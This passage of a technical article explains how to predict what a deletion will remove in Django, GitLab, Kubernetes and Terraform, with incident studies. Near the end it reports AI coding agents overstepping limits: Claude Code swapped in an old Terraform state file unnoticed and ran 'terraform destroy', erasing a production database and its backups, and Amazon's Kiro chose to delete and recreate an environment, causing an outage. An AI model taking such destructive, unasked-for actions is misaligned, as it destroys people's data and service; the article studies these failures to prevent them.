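| When the worker runs and how much it may delete | The worker's code and schedule | No |
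| Which deletions are still waiting | The queue | Yes, by querying it |

An analyzer for triggers would correctly report that deleting a project inserts a row into the queue, which looks harmless. A rehearsal in a transaction would count the same insert, but the rollback would remove it before the worker could read it. Neither would count the pipelines that the worker later deletes. GitLab's guide gives an example list of unconverted keys between the two groups of tables, including 17 cascading keys that point at `projects`. A catalog query would find all 17 before conversion and none afterwards, although the deletions still happen.

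The configuration file is still a declared rule, so a program can collect every entry with `table: projects`, add the arrows to its graph and count the matching rows on the CI server. It needs the file from the running GitLab version, the file in which GitLab assigns tables to databases, and a connection to both servers. It also has to continue past the pipelines, because `ci_pipelines` has its own trigger, which queues the IDs of the pipelines the worker deletes so that later runs can deal with their children.

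The worker runs every minute, alternating between databases if there are two. Each run stops after 30 seconds of database queries or a maximum number of changes. If the worker can't finish a batch in three attempts, it postpones the batch for ten minutes. Deleting a large project can involve several million rows, so the cascade may take a long time. It can also stall, according to the GitLab issue report *LooseForeignKeys::CleanupWorker silently falls behind; loose_foreign_keys_deleted_records grows unbounded*, which covers large installations that customers run themselves. In some of these cases, the worker finishes without an error but deletes nothing.

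These delays can mislead an agent that checks its work. If it deletes a project and immediately looks for the pipelines, it will probably still find them and could conclude that they are safe. The queue would show that the project's deletion was pending, but not how many child rows remained, because it stores the IDs of deleted parents.

### Using the application to preview a deletion

The code that finds the related objects can also produce a preview. Before a person deletes something in Django's admin site, a confirmation page lists the related objects that would go with it. The page uses `NestedObjects`, a version of the collector that loads every object so that it can display them. A check running inside the application can use the same class without calling `delete()`:

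```python
from django.contrib.admin.utils import NestedObjects
from django.db import transaction

with transaction.atomic():
    preview = NestedObjects(using="default")
    preview.collect([customer])
    for model, objects in preview.data.items():
        print(model._meta.label, len(objects))
    transaction.set_rollback(True)
```

For customer 42, this prints 1 customer, 310 orders, 870 order lines and 3 contracts. The ordinary `Collector` is easier to misread because its `data` would hold only 314 objects, with the order lines in a separate list of fast deletes. A check that uses `Collector` also has to count the rows matched by the queries in that list.

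The rollback is there because collecting can write to the database. A field can use `SET()` with a function that supplies the replacement value. In Django's example, the function looks up a user named "deleted" and creates that user if it doesn't exist. Debian's copy of the code shows that Django calls this function while collecting, so a preview can add a row.

Running `customer.delete()` as a test and rolling it back would be much riskier, because Django sends the signals inside the transaction and a rollback wouldn't restore the three contract files. Collecting stops before Django sends any signals.

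Django doesn't document either class as a public interface, so an upgrade could break the preview. Shai raised the idea of changing that in *Make django.db.models.deletion.Collector public?*. Romain Garrigues replied in 2016 that he had needed something similar and had built a separate package to collect related objects, which he used daily on a project with more than 300 tables. For Django 6.1, combining the collector with a catalog search makes sense, because Django doesn't need to load the rows that `DB_CASCADE` deletes.

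A check that has no access to the running application can build the graph from source code. In Django, every foreign key definition must include `on_delete`, and in Rails the `dependent` options are in the model classes. The graph shows which tables a delete can affect, but counting the rows requires a query. The graph is also reliable only if the source matches the deployed version.

A test run can find effects that the model definitions don't show. Developers can create a customer in an isolated copy, delete the customer through the application and read the log of SQL queries. The log includes SQL sent by signal functions and custom methods, but only for the branches that the test customer triggers. The customer needs contracts to trigger the file deletion, and even then the log shows only the contracts' rows, because removing a file isn't an SQL query. For GitLab, the test also has to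 run the worker until the queue is empty.

### Effects that the preview misses

The preview lists what the collector would delete, but the collector doesn't call custom `delete()` methods. If the shop's `Customer` class had one that also closed an account at a payment company, the preview wouldn't show that closure. During a real cascade, Django doesn't call custom `delete()` methods on the related objects either, so a custom method on the order class may run when somebody deletes an order directly but not when Django deletes the order along with its customer. A check has to take into account which object the request names and which method it calls.

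Signals are easier to detect. Django can report whether any function is registered for a model's deletion signals, and the collector uses this to decide whether a fast delete is possible. A check could therefore flag `Contract` and look for the function's source code. If that function sends a web request to another company, the check should report the effect as unknown, as it would for a trigger that calls an outside program.

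Some references have no foreign key even in the application's own database. In a *polymorphic reference*, one column stores the kind of object and another stores its ID, so a single comments table can hold comments on customers, orders and products. An ordinary foreign key can't do this because it always points to one table. Django's collector follows such a reference only if the parent's class declares the reverse relation. If `Customer` doesn't declare it, deleting customer 42 leaves the comments behind, and neither the catalog nor the collector will list them.

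All these methods require access to the application or its source, which an agent using a hosted product usually doesn't have. GitLab publishes its configuration file, so an outsider can at least read which tables a deletion affects. If the source code is private, the agent has only the documentation and perhaps a test account, unless the company's API offers a preview. The company could build that preview from its own collector and return the counts before accepting the deletion.

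## Datadog and CERN: deletion in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs programs on a cluster of machines. Users describe what should exist, such as three running copies of a website, in *objects* that the cluster's API server stores in a database called etcd. Controllers then start, replace or remove programs, disks and network connections until the cluster matches the stored objects. A delete request also changes the stored objects, and controllers do the remaining cleanup afterwards, much as GitLab's cleanup worker deletes a project's pipelines after somebody has deleted the project.

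### Owner references

Suppose the invented shop runs its website on Kubernetes. A *Deployment* object named `web` specifies three copies of the web server. The Deployment's controller creates a *ReplicaSet*, which keeps a fixed number of copies running, and the ReplicaSet's controller creates the copies, called *pods*. The shop released a new version last week, so an older ReplicaSet with no pods still exists in case somebody wants to return to the previous version.

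Each ReplicaSet and pod has an *owner reference*, which identifies the object it depends on by name and by a unique identifier (UID). For one of the pods it looks like this, with shortened UIDs:

```yaml
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: web-7f9-x2k
  namespace: shop
  uid: 91ac...
  ownerReferences:
  - apiVersion: apps/v1
    kind: ReplicaSet
    name: web-7f9
    uid: 4fdc...
    controller: true
    blockOwnerDeletion: true
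```

If an agent deletes `web`, a controller called the *garbage collector* finds that the owner of both ReplicaSets no longer exists. It deletes them, then the three pods. According to Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection*, the caller can choose how this happens:

| Policy | The Deployment | Its ReplicaSets and pods |
|---|---|---|
| Background (the default) | The server deletes it immediately | The garbage collector deletes them afterwards |
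| Foreground | It stays visible, marked for deletion, until the blocking dependents are gone | The garbage collector deletes them first |
| Orphan | The server deletes it | They stay, and the pods keep running |

The reply to a delete request doesn't list the dependents. In an example from Kubernetes' *Use Cascading Deletion in a Cluster*, a background deletion returns `Success` with the name, type and UID of the Deployment. An agent that looks for the pods a moment later may still find them running. Foreground deletion gives better evidence that the dependents are gone, because the owner disappears only after they do. But it waits only for dependents that have `blockOwnerDeletion` set to true and are in the garbage collector's cache, which can lack types that the collector is unable to list.

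An edit can also cause a deletion. Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents* requires an owner that belongs to a namespace to be in the same namespace as its dependent. Otherwise, Kubernetes treats the owner as absent, and the garbage collector may delete the dependent. An agent that adds a mistaken owner reference to an object could therefore cause that object to be deleted without sending a delete request.

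### Finding the dependents of one object

The `web` Deployment has no list of its dependents, because each dependent stores its own reference. PostgreSQL also records a foreign key on the child table, but one catalog query finds every key that points at a given parent. Kubernetes has no such catalog. The link belongs to individual objects, so a check has to read the objects themselves:

1. Put the UID of the object to be deleted in a set.
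2. Ask the API server for every type of object it offers.
3. List the objects of each type and read their owner references.
4. Add every object that has an owner in the set and no surviving owner outside it.
5. Repeat step 4 until it adds nothing.

The condition in step 4 matters because an object with two owners survives until both are gone. This shell script finds the direct dependents of `web`:

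```sh
OWNER=$(kubectl get deployment web -n shop \
          -o jsonpath='{.metadata.uid}')
for type in $(kubectl api-resources --verbs=list --namespaced -o name)
do
  kubectl get "$type" -n shop -o json | jq -r --arg uid "$OWNER" '
    .items[]
    | select(any(.metadata.ownerReferences[]?; .uid == $uid))
    | "\(.kind) \(.metadata.name)"'
done
```

It prints the two ReplicaSets. Running it again with the newer ReplicaSet's UID prints the three pods, so deleting `web` removes six objects in total. If an owner doesn't belong to a namespace, the search has to cover all namespaces, because the owner's dependents can be in any of them.

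On a large cluster, this means reading a lot of data to check one object. The API can return just the metadata for each object, according to the Kubernetes documentation, and this makes the lists much smaller. If the check can't list a type because it lacks permission or the service behind that type is down, it should report the type as unknown, as it should for an unreadable child table in PostgreSQL.

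The lists are also read at slightly different times, and Kubernetes has no transaction that would make them a consistent snapshot. A delete request can include a precondition, such as the UID that the check found for `web`, so that the server refuses if somebody has since replaced `web` with a new Deployment of the same name, but it can't include a similar precondition for the dependents.

### Deleting without permission

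An agent that has permission to delete Deployments but not pods can still remove pods by deleting their Deployment. The garbage collector sends the resulting delete requests under its own account, so the server checks the collector's permissions, not the agent's.

An audit log in Red Hat's *Generic-garbage-collector deleted the Service Account resource* shows one of these requests. In November 2022, a customer's compliance jobs could no longer start because the `rerunner` service account they needed was missing. The log lists `generic-garbage-collector` as the user that deleted it and shows that the collector's cluster-wide role allowed the deletion. It doesn't show which earlier change triggered the deletion.

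### Namespaces and custom resource definitions

A *namespace* is a named section of the cluster that contains other objects. When a namespace is deleted, another controller, the namespace controller, gets the list of object types from the API server and deletes every object of each type in the namespace, regardless of owner references. The shop's Deployment would be deleted, along with objects that have no owner, such as the *Service* that gives the website its network address. Every object in a namespace carries the namespace's name, so a check only needs to list and count them.

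Kubernetes used to delete a namespace's contents in an unpredictable order. A *network policy*, which restricts the connections a pod can make, could disappear while the pod was still running. InfoQ (2025) describes this as a security vulnerability, CVE-2024-7598, because a compromised pod could use the gap to bypass the restrictions. Under *KEP-5080* (2024), a Kubernetes design document, the controller first deletes all pods, waits until they have stopped, and then deletes everything else in no defined order. This became a stable feature in version 1.34 in August 2025. The design deliberately omits a graph of dependencies between objects and does not cover resources outside the cluster.

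A *custom resource definition* (CRD) adds a new type of object to the cluster. The shop might use one to add a type called `Database`, so that developers can request a database as they request a Deployment. Deleting the definition deletes every `Database` object in every namespace. These objects don't list the definition as their owner, so a search through owner references would find none of them. The check needs a separate rule for CRDs that lists all objects of the defined type across the cluster.

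Broadcom's *Deleting all CRDs from the Management and Workload clusters* describes a customer who accidentally deleted every CRD in a cluster and had no etcd backup. Broadcom said that recovery wasn't possible and that the customer would have to redeploy all clusters and applications. A CRD looks like schema, so an agent cleaning up after an uninstalled program could easily mistake it for a leftover.

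### Finalizers and resources outside the cluster

Deleting an object from etcd doesn't by itself remove a disk at a cloud provider. Kubernetes connects the two through *finalizers*, which are text labels on an object that delay its deletion. When a client deletes an object with finalizers, the server only records the time in the object's `deletionTimestamp` field. Each responsible controller then does its cleanup, such as deleting a load balancer, and removes its finalizer. The controllers can work in any order, and the server deletes the object once no finalizers remain.

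A finalizer shows that some program will probably act on a deletion, but it is only a label, so a check can't tell from it what the program will do. It is like finding a PostgreSQL trigger whose source code is missing. Kubernetes documents its own finalizers, such as `kubernetes.io/pv-protection`, which delays the deletion of a volume that is still in use, but a company's own finalizer could stand for sending an email or dropping a database. A controller can also react to a deletion without a finalizer, so the absence of one doesn't prove that nothing will happen.

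Anyone with permission to edit an object can remove its finalizers by hand. In *Clean Up Your Room!*, Alpar does this with a single command, after which the object is gone. KEP-5080 recommends the same step for a namespace whose deletion has stalled, so an agent trying to finish a stuck deletion will probably find that advice. The controller may then never do its cleanup, which leaves a disk or database running with no object in the cluster to show that it exists.

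The rule for disks is easier to look up. A program requests storage with a *PersistentVolumeClaim*, which belongs to a namespace. Kubernetes connects the claim to a *PersistentVolume*, which represents the disk and belongs to no namespace. The volume's *reclaim policy* determines what happens to the disk when somebody deletes the claim. `Delete`, the usual default for disks that Kubernetes creates on request, removes the disk and its data, while `Retain` keeps the disk. A check can follow each claim to its volume and read the policy.

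Until recently, Kubernetes ignored a `Delete` policy and left the disk in place if somebody deleted the volume object before the claim, according to *KEP-2644* (2021). The fix, which became stable in version 1.33, uses a finalizer to keep the volume object until the physical disk is gone. The main risk, according to the document, is that some users may have relied on the disk surviving. The same two commands can therefore leave the data intact on an old cluster and destroy it on a new one, so a check has to account for the version or look for the finalizer.

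The shop's namespace now contains `web`, a Service with a load balancer at the cloud provider, a claim for customers' uploaded files, and one `Database` object:

| | Delete Deployment `web` | Delete namespace `shop` | Delete the CRD for `Database` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `web`, 2 ReplicaSets, 3 pods | Deleted | Deleted | Kept |
| Service and load balancer | Kept | Deleted | Kept |
| Claim for uploaded files | Kept | Deleted | Kept |
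| Disk with the files | Kept | Depends on the reclaim policy | Kept |
| `Database` object | Kept | Deleted | Deleted, also in all other namespaces |
| The database itself, outside the cluster | Kept | Depends on the controller's code | Depends on the controller's code |

### What a dry run of a delete reports

Kubernetes has a built-in dry run for every request that changes something. The server runs every normal stage, including permission checks and admission rules, except the last, which saves the result. The aim, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), is to see whether a request would have succeeded and what would have happened. This works well for edits because the server returns the complete object as it would have saved it.

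For a delete, it reports almost nothing about the reach. Suppose the agent runs this command:

```sh
kubectl delete namespace shop --dry-run=server
```

A server-side dry run of a namespace deletion prints one line, `namespace "shop" deleted (server dry run)`, whether the namespace is empty or holds thousands of objects. Kubernetes controllers act only after the server has saved a change. A dry run saves nothing, so the garbage collector and the namespace controller never act, and the output can't include their deletions. PostgreSQL, by contrast, runs a cascade inside the transaction that deletes the parent, so a trial delete that is later rolled back includes the cascade.

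The dry run shows whether the object exists, whether the caller may delete it, and whether an admission rule would block the deletion. It needs the same permission as the real request, so a guard with read-only access can't run it.

Kubernetes guarantees that a dry run has no side effects, but this depends on each object type implementing dry runs correctly. OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, adds a type for tagged program images. Red Hat's *'oc delete istag/$ISTAG --dry-run=server' is unexpectedly deleting the object from the server* shows that in OpenShift 4.15, the command printed "(server dry run)" but deleted the tag. Red Hat later fixed the bug. Before relying on dry runs for an added type, an agent's developers should try one on a disposable object.

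According to Last Week in Kubernetes Development, `kubectl delete` now prints the namespace. Its output used to omit this, which made it ambiguous for anyone working in several namespaces. An agent that deletes `web` from production instead of staging could now notice the mistake, though only after the deletion. The output still doesn't include the number of dependents.

### Datadog: a deletion that waited four days

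Bernaille's 2020 talk, *How the OOM-Killer Deleted my Namespace (and Other Kubernetes Tales)*, described how everything in a namespace at the monitoring company Datadog disappeared on 17 February at 14:30. The audit log showed delete calls that day for all the resources in the namespace, but none for the namespace itself. Engineers found that the namespace's delete call had been made four days earlier, on 13 February.

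The engineer who owned the namespace had not knowingly deleted it. They were moving to a new way of deploying with Helm, a tool that installs sets of Kubernetes objects from a package called a *chart*. Under the old method, an object removed from the chart kept running, but the new method deleted it. Somebody moved the namespace out of the chart while reorganizing it, and the next deployment sent the delete request.

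The contents survived at first because of a fault in an unrelated service. The namespace controller must list all object types before it can delete the objects of each type. One of those types came from `metrics-server`, which reports programs' processor and memory use. That service was failing, so the controller couldn't complete its list, deleted nothing, and kept retrying for four days.

`metrics-server` had failed because it was still using an old security certificate. It needs a fresh one from time to time, and a helper program in the same pod signals it to load the new one. The signal works only if the two programs can see each other's processes, and Kubernetes had at some point moved the pod to a machine with an older system image that lacked this feature. On 17 February, the machine's out-of-memory killer, which stops programs when memory runs short, killed `metrics-server`. The service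 restarted, loaded the current certificate and began to work. The controller then completed its list and deleted everything in the namespace.

Anyone who checked on 13 February could have listed the namespace's contents and predicted what the request would delete. The failing service supplied only measurements, so nothing of value would have been missing from the list. But nobody could have predicted when the deletion would happen, because it was waiting for a repair that no one had planned. An engineer who noticed the broken service and restarted it would have caused the namespace to be destroyed.

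As with GitLab's pipelines, looking at the contents after the deletion request would have been misleading, but here it would have stayed misleading for days. The reliable sign was the `deletionTimestamp` on the namespace, which was present for all four days. A check for that field can run before any request, including one that only restarts a service. Kubernetes doesn't let anyone cancel a deletion once the server has recorded it, but four days is long enough to copy the contents elsewhere.

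Since Kubernetes 1.14, according to Bernaille, the controller deletes as much as it can when it fails to discover a type, so with that version most of Datadog's objects would have been deleted on the first day. Since 1.16, the namespace's status shows the error that is holding up the deletion. Other parts of Kubernetes can stall in a similar way. Red Hat's *Cascading deletion does not work according to the ownerReference dependents* describes a cluster where a deleted Deployment's ReplicaSet remained because the garbage collector couldn't update its cache.

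The fixed order in version 1.34 can also delay deletion. The controller now waits for all pods to stop, so one pod with a finalizer that nobody removes can block the deletion of every other object in the namespace. KEP-5080 acknowledges that the deletion might hang in this case. Once somebody removes the finalizer, deletion continues with the claims and their disks.

### CERN: one wrong address

A team of five at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, hosts about 8,000 websites and other applications on Kubernetes. *When One Line Took Thousands of Websites Offline* (Barros and Henschel, 2023) describes a deployment that took down thousands of the websites. The deployment made a small change that disabled one version of Drupal, the software behind many of CERN's websites.

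| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:44 | Engineers push the change to production |
| 14:50 | First alerts from monitoring and users |
| 15:23 | They reset the cluster's configuration to the last working state, still without knowing the cause |
| 15:25 | They switch off the controllers |
| 16:40 | They understand the full scale of the outage |
| 17:00 | They start with the most important websites |
| 21:00 | CERN's home page, home.cern, is back |
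| Next day, 09:00 | They prepare and test a procedure for restoring all websites |
| 11:45 | They ask the database team for help |
| 16:00 | They have recovered all the cluster's resources |

The tool that deployed the change had a subtle bug, introduced just before, that made one component in the production cluster connect to the staging environment. CERN's clusters rely on *operators*, which are controllers written for a particular custom type or task. One of them, the AuthZ operator, manages the lifecycle of each *project*, a namespace with some extra settings, and can delete projects.

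CERN's *Explain what "lifecycle operations" mean* describes a separate service, the Authorization API, as the source of truth for whether an application still exists. The operator regularly queries that service and updates the cluster to match, which is useful when somebody leaves CERN and their old websites should be deleted. With the wrong address, the operator presumably queried the staging service about production websites, received the answer that they didn't exist, and deleted their projects. CERN had protected the operator against invalid states, such as getting no response, but not against a valid response from the wrong server.

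Restoring the correct address in the configuration didn't bring back the websites, because it didn't recreate the deleted projects. The websites also had storage volumes, databases, and entries in the Authorization API outside the cluster. Barros and Henschel restored the Kubernetes objects with the backup tool Velero. The storage volumes had survived because their reclaim policy was `Retain`. Each volume still held the UID of its deleted claim. The restored claim had a new UID, so the engineers removed the old one from the volume to let the two connect. They also removed a note from each volume where CERN's own software had recorded a deletion time. The note's name suggests that deletion of the volumes was only delayed, and that a slow recovery could have lost them as well.

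### What a check could have read at CERN

A pre-execution check would have seen a request to update a cluster's configuration, with no delete in it. Some of the information needed to predict the outcome was nonetheless in readable settings:

| Fact | Where it was recorded |
|---|---|
| Deleting a project deletes the websites in it | The list of objects in its namespace |
| The storage volumes would survive at first | Their reclaim policy |
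| The AuthZ operator may delete projects | The operator's permissions in the cluster |
| Whether a project goes when its application disappears from the Authorization API | A setting for each project |
| Which Authorization API the operator asks | The operator's own configuration |
| How the operator interprets a missing application, and how it cleans up outside resources | The operators' code |
| What the staging service would return about production websites | The contents of the staging service |

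The setting in the fourth row is part of a `ProjectLifecyclePolicy` object, which CERN's *authz-operator* documents. Owner references could at most have helped to list the parts of each website after it was deleted. Only the operator's code, combined with data on another server, connected an address in the operator's configuration to thousands of projects.

Barros and Henschel recommend previewing the output of a configuration change, because a code review covers only the input. Comparing the old and new configuration would probably have shown the changed address, and a reviewer who saw the word "staging" in a production cluster should have stopped there. But the preview would have shown only one altered line, with no count of the websites affected, and a Kubernetes dry run would have accepted the new address.

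CERN could have gotten the count by running the new version of the operator in a mode that reports the deletions it would make without sending them. It could have approximated this with ordinary Kubernetes permissions by giving a test copy of the operator read access to the production projects but no right to delete, then counting its refused requests. That works only if the copy can't change anything outside the cluster, which the operator's developers would have to ensure.

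A limit inside the operator would work without any prediction. If the operator normally deletes a few projects a day, it could pause for a person's approval before deleting fifty in a minute. Barros and Henschel instead propose taking the website offline first and deleting its contents only after a grace period of between a week and three months. With that delay, the websites would still have gone down at 14:50, but their data would have stayed in place, and the engineers could have switched them back on instead of rebuilding them from backups.

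## Terraform: replacement and deletion inside a configuration change

Terraform, a widely used program for managing cloud resources, prints a list of planned changes before it makes any. CERN's engineers would have needed a specially restricted copy of their operator to get a similar list of the projects it was about to delete. Terraform's list catches many problems, but it is easy to misread and omits some of the worst losses.

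### Configuration, state and plan

Terraform is a tool for *infrastructure as code*. Engineers write text files, called the *configuration*, that describe the servers, networks and databases they want, and Terraform creates those objects. It also keeps a *state file*, which records the real objects it manages and links each one to its description in the configuration. A plugin called a *provider* sends the requests to a particular cloud, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS).

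HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, from the company that develops Terraform, describes how the tool computes a *plan*. It reads the current settings of the objects in the state file, compares them with the configuration, and proposes actions that would make the two match. A second command, `terraform apply`, carries the actions out. According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, Terraform:

- creates resources that are in the configuration but not in the state
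- destroys resources that are in the state but not in the configuration
- updates resources in place if their settings have changed
- destroys and re-creates resources if a setting has changed and the cloud's API can't change it in place

An edit can therefore destroy a resource without mentioning deletion, either by changing the wrong setting or by leaving something out.

### One added line that replaces a database

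Suppose the invented shop's database runs on Amazon RDS, AWS's service for hosted databases, and somebody asks an agent to encrypt it. The agent adds one line:

```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
  engine              = "postgres"
  instance_class      = "db.t4g.medium"
  allocated_storage   = 100
  skip_final_snapshot = true
  storage_encrypted   = true    # the new line
}
```

RDS can't encrypt an existing database in place, so the plan looks roughly like this:

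```
# aws_db_instance.shop must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
      ~ endpoint          = "shop.c1x..." -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Terraform would delete the database and create an empty one with the same name. The summary on the last line would be the same if the edit had added one harmless object and removed another, so anyone who reads only that line can miss the replacement.

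In the HashiCorp forum thread *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*, a user made this edit and asked how to add encryption without losing the database. The reply pointed to the AWS provider's source code, which marks the encryption setting as `ForceNew`. The usual way to keep the data is to take a snapshot, make an encrypted copy of it, and create the new database from that copy. Terraform doesn't plan these steps automatically. Its export of a provider's schema omits the `ForceNew` marking, so the practical way to check whether an edit forces a replacement is to run a plan.

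### The plan as data

A program doesn't have to interpret the printed text, because Terraform can save a plan and convert it to JSON. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* documents the format. The entry for the shop's database, shortened, would be:

```json
{
  "address": "aws_db_instance.shop",
  "type": "aws_db_instance",
  "change": {
    "actions": ["delete", "create"],
    "before": { "storage_encrypted": false },
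    "after": { "storage_encrypted": true },
    "after_unknown": { "endpoint": true },
    "replace_paths": [["storage_encrypted"]]
  },
  "action_reason": "replace_because_cannot_update"
}
```

`replace_paths` names the setting responsible. If Terraform creates the new object before it destroys the old one, the order in `actions` is reversed. HashiCorp chose this notation so that a program can search the list for `delete` and find every case in which an object will disappear. A check can use that to protect *stateful* resources, the ones that hold data:

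```sh
terraform plan -out=tfplan
terraform show -json tfplan | jq -e '
  [ .resource_changes[]
    | select(.type | IN("aws_db_instance", "aws_s3_bucket",
                        "aws_ebs_volume"))
    | select(any(.change.actions[]; . == "delete"))
    | .address ] == []' && terraform apply tfplan
```

The script applies the plan only if no resource of the listed types has a delete action. It applies the saved file because a plain `terraform apply` would compute a new plan that nobody had checked.

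Whoever writes the list of protected types may forget one, or leave out an encryption key because it holds no data, even though destroying the key makes the data encrypted with it unreadable. A stricter script would allow deletion only of types listed as disposable, so it would block the deletion of a forgotten type instead of allowing it. The rule shouldn't depend on `action_reason`, which HashiCorp describes as a display hint whose values may change.

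### Replacements that nobody edited for

In *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created*, another forum user made a minor change unrelated to their database, and Terraform planned to replace the database. The only difference they found was that their configuration specified an encrypted database, but they had created it from a snapshot of an unencrypted one. If this mismatch was the cause, it existed before the edit, and any change that led to a new plan would have exposed it.

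CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code service, has a similar preview called a *change set*. For each resource it would modify, the change set lists `Replacement` as `True`, `False` or `Conditional`. `Conditional` means that CloudFormation can't yet determine whether it will replace the resource, typically because a setting that would force a replacement depends on another resource that is also changing. In this situation, Terraform usually plans the replacement, even though the new value may turn out to be the same as the old one. A script that checks only for `True` will miss possible deletions, so it should count `Conditional` too.

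In *Can't push updates due to Cloudformation RDS template change*, a user of the deployment platform Convox wanted to release a small update to an application. Convox's new template set encryption to "false", whereas the old one had left it unset. The database was unencrypted either way, but CloudFormation treated the edit as one that required replacement. It then rejected the update because it can't replace a custom-named resource. That restriction exists to avoid name conflicts, so it protected the data only by luck.

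### What a plan leaves out

A Terraform plan lists resources but not the data they hold. The shop's database gets the same entry whether it holds 60,000 orders or none, so a check has to connect to the database and count the orders.

Some values, such as the new database's address, don't exist until Terraform applies the plan, and `after_unknown` marks them. Programs outside Terraform that still have the old address will stop working, but the plan can't list them. A resource can have a *provisioner*, a script that Terraform runs when it creates or destroys the resource. The JSON shows the kind of provisioner, but, as with a database trigger, somebody has to read the code to know what it will do.

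Real resources may also change after Terraform makes the plan. The plan's JSON lists differences between the last recorded state and the real objects under `resource_drift`, but only those that arose before planning. Terraform rejects a saved plan if the state file has changed since, but not necessarily if someone has edited a resource directly in AWS. With `-refresh=false`, Terraform skips reading the real objects, which HashiCorp warns can make a plan incomplete or incorrect. An agent might well choose that option because it makes planning faster.

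The plan's most serious omission is what the cloud deletes along with a resource. AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* states that deleting an RDS database also deletes its automated backups by default, while manual snapshots are kept. Railway's volume backups disappeared in much the same way. The plan doesn't count the automated backups because they aren't resources in the Terraform configuration. In the shop's case, it would still read "1 to destroy" even though 30 days of backups would also be deleted.

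AWS documents this rule. The plan's `before` values include `delete_automated_backups` and `skip_final_snapshot`, which determine what the provider will request from AWS. A check can read both settings and then query AWS for existing backups and snapshots.

### Deletion protection and how it fails

| Protection | What it does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| RDS deletion protection | AWS refuses to delete the database | Anyone who may modify the database can turn it off |
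| Terraform's `prevent_destroy` | Terraform rejects a plan that would destroy the resource | It disappears if someone removes the resource's block from the configuration |
| Final snapshot | AWS saves a copy before deleting | `skip_final_snapshot = true` turns it off |
| Retained automated backups | AWS keeps the backups after the deletion | The default is to delete them, and retained ones expire |

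Deletion protection is the strongest of these because it runs on AWS's servers. AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018) says that it applies to the web console, the command line and the API. But according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, it is on by default only for databases created in the console, so it must be set explicitly for databases created by Terraform. Turning the protection off takes one command and causes no outage. A check that looks only for deletions would miss that command, which should get the same scrutiny as the deletion it makes possible.

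`prevent_destroy` stops a plan before Terraform has changed anything. AWS's protection produces an error only when Terraform tries to delete the database, by which time it may already have changed other resources. However, Terraform doesn't store `prevent_destroy` in the state file, so if an agent deletes the whole resource block, it also deletes the protection, and the next `apply` destroys the database. A reply in *Prevent_destroy should be able to be silent. Terraform modules need persistent resources* explains that a developer can make Terraform forget a resource without destroying it by replacing the block with a `removed` block that contains `destroy = false`.

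The user who wanted encryption had set both protections, and `prevent_destroy` stopped the plan. Terraform's error message listed two ways to continue, one of which was to disable `prevent_destroy`.

A final snapshot limits the damage from a deletion but doesn't prevent the deletion. The same user's configuration had `skip_final_snapshot = true`, a common setting because it makes test databases easy to remove. Changing it to `false` in the same edit that triggers the replacement doesn't help, because the provider deletes the old database using the settings in the state file. AWS also can't take a final snapshot unless the database is in its normal "available" state, so a database that has already failed may not get one.

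### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free data courses. On 26 February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used Terraform to destroy the courses' production database. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes the steps he and the agent took that led to this.

He was moving a different website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform configuration that already managed the course platform. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one.

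Without that file, Terraform had no record of existing resources, so it planned to create everything. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the `apply`, but it had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, using AWS's command-line program. Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison.

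The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice. It then had trouble deleting the duplicates one by one and said it would use `terraform destroy`, because Terraform should remove what Terraform had created. That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it go ahead.

`terraform destroy` deletes every object in the state file, so its reach had changed completely:

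| State file in use | What it listed | Effect of the command |
|---|---|---|
| None, during the first `apply` | Nothing | `apply` began to create duplicates |
| The new file, after the `apply` | The duplicates | `destroy` would have removed them |
| The old file, from the archive | The production system | `destroy` removed production |

The database was gone, along with its network, load balancers and server cluster. The database had held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The automated snapshots had disappeared too. The console still listed the event for that morning's 2 a.m. backup, but clicking it opened nothing.

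The small setup mistake on the new laptop, which Fortune (2026) gives as the root cause, explains the duplicates but not the deletion. Without a state file, `terraform destroy` would have had nothing to destroy. It became dangerous only once the missing file was back in place.

Around midnight Grigorev opened a support ticket, then upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS confirmed that the deletion request had covered the snapshots, but found one on its side that he couldn't see. About 24 hours after the deletion, AWS had restored that snapshot, and he rebuilt the database from it. The table of course answers alone had 1,943,200 rows. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether such recovery is possible. *DeleteDBInstance* states that deleted automated backups can't be recovered, while *Deleting a DB instance* advises customers to contact support immediately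 because recovery might be possible for up to six days. A check should assume that deleted automated backups can't be recovered.

`terraform plan -destroy` would have shown the problem in advance, because it lists each object that `terraform destroy` would delete. The script above would have rejected the list because it contained an `aws_db_instance`, without having to determine which state file was the right one. The agent could also have compared the list with the duplicates it had just identified.

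Human approval didn't help. Grigorev had read the agent's proposal, and he says in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he knows Terraform well enough to teach it, but the command `terraform destroy` doesn't list what it will delete. He blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he hadn't tested. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and he reviews every plan himself. He also keeps backups outside Terraform, has turned on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS, and restores the latest backup to a test database every night.

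### Amazon's Kiro agent, December 2025

The Financial Times reported a similar decision at Amazon itself. According to The Decoder's summary, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. The Stack quotes a senior employee who called this and another recent outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

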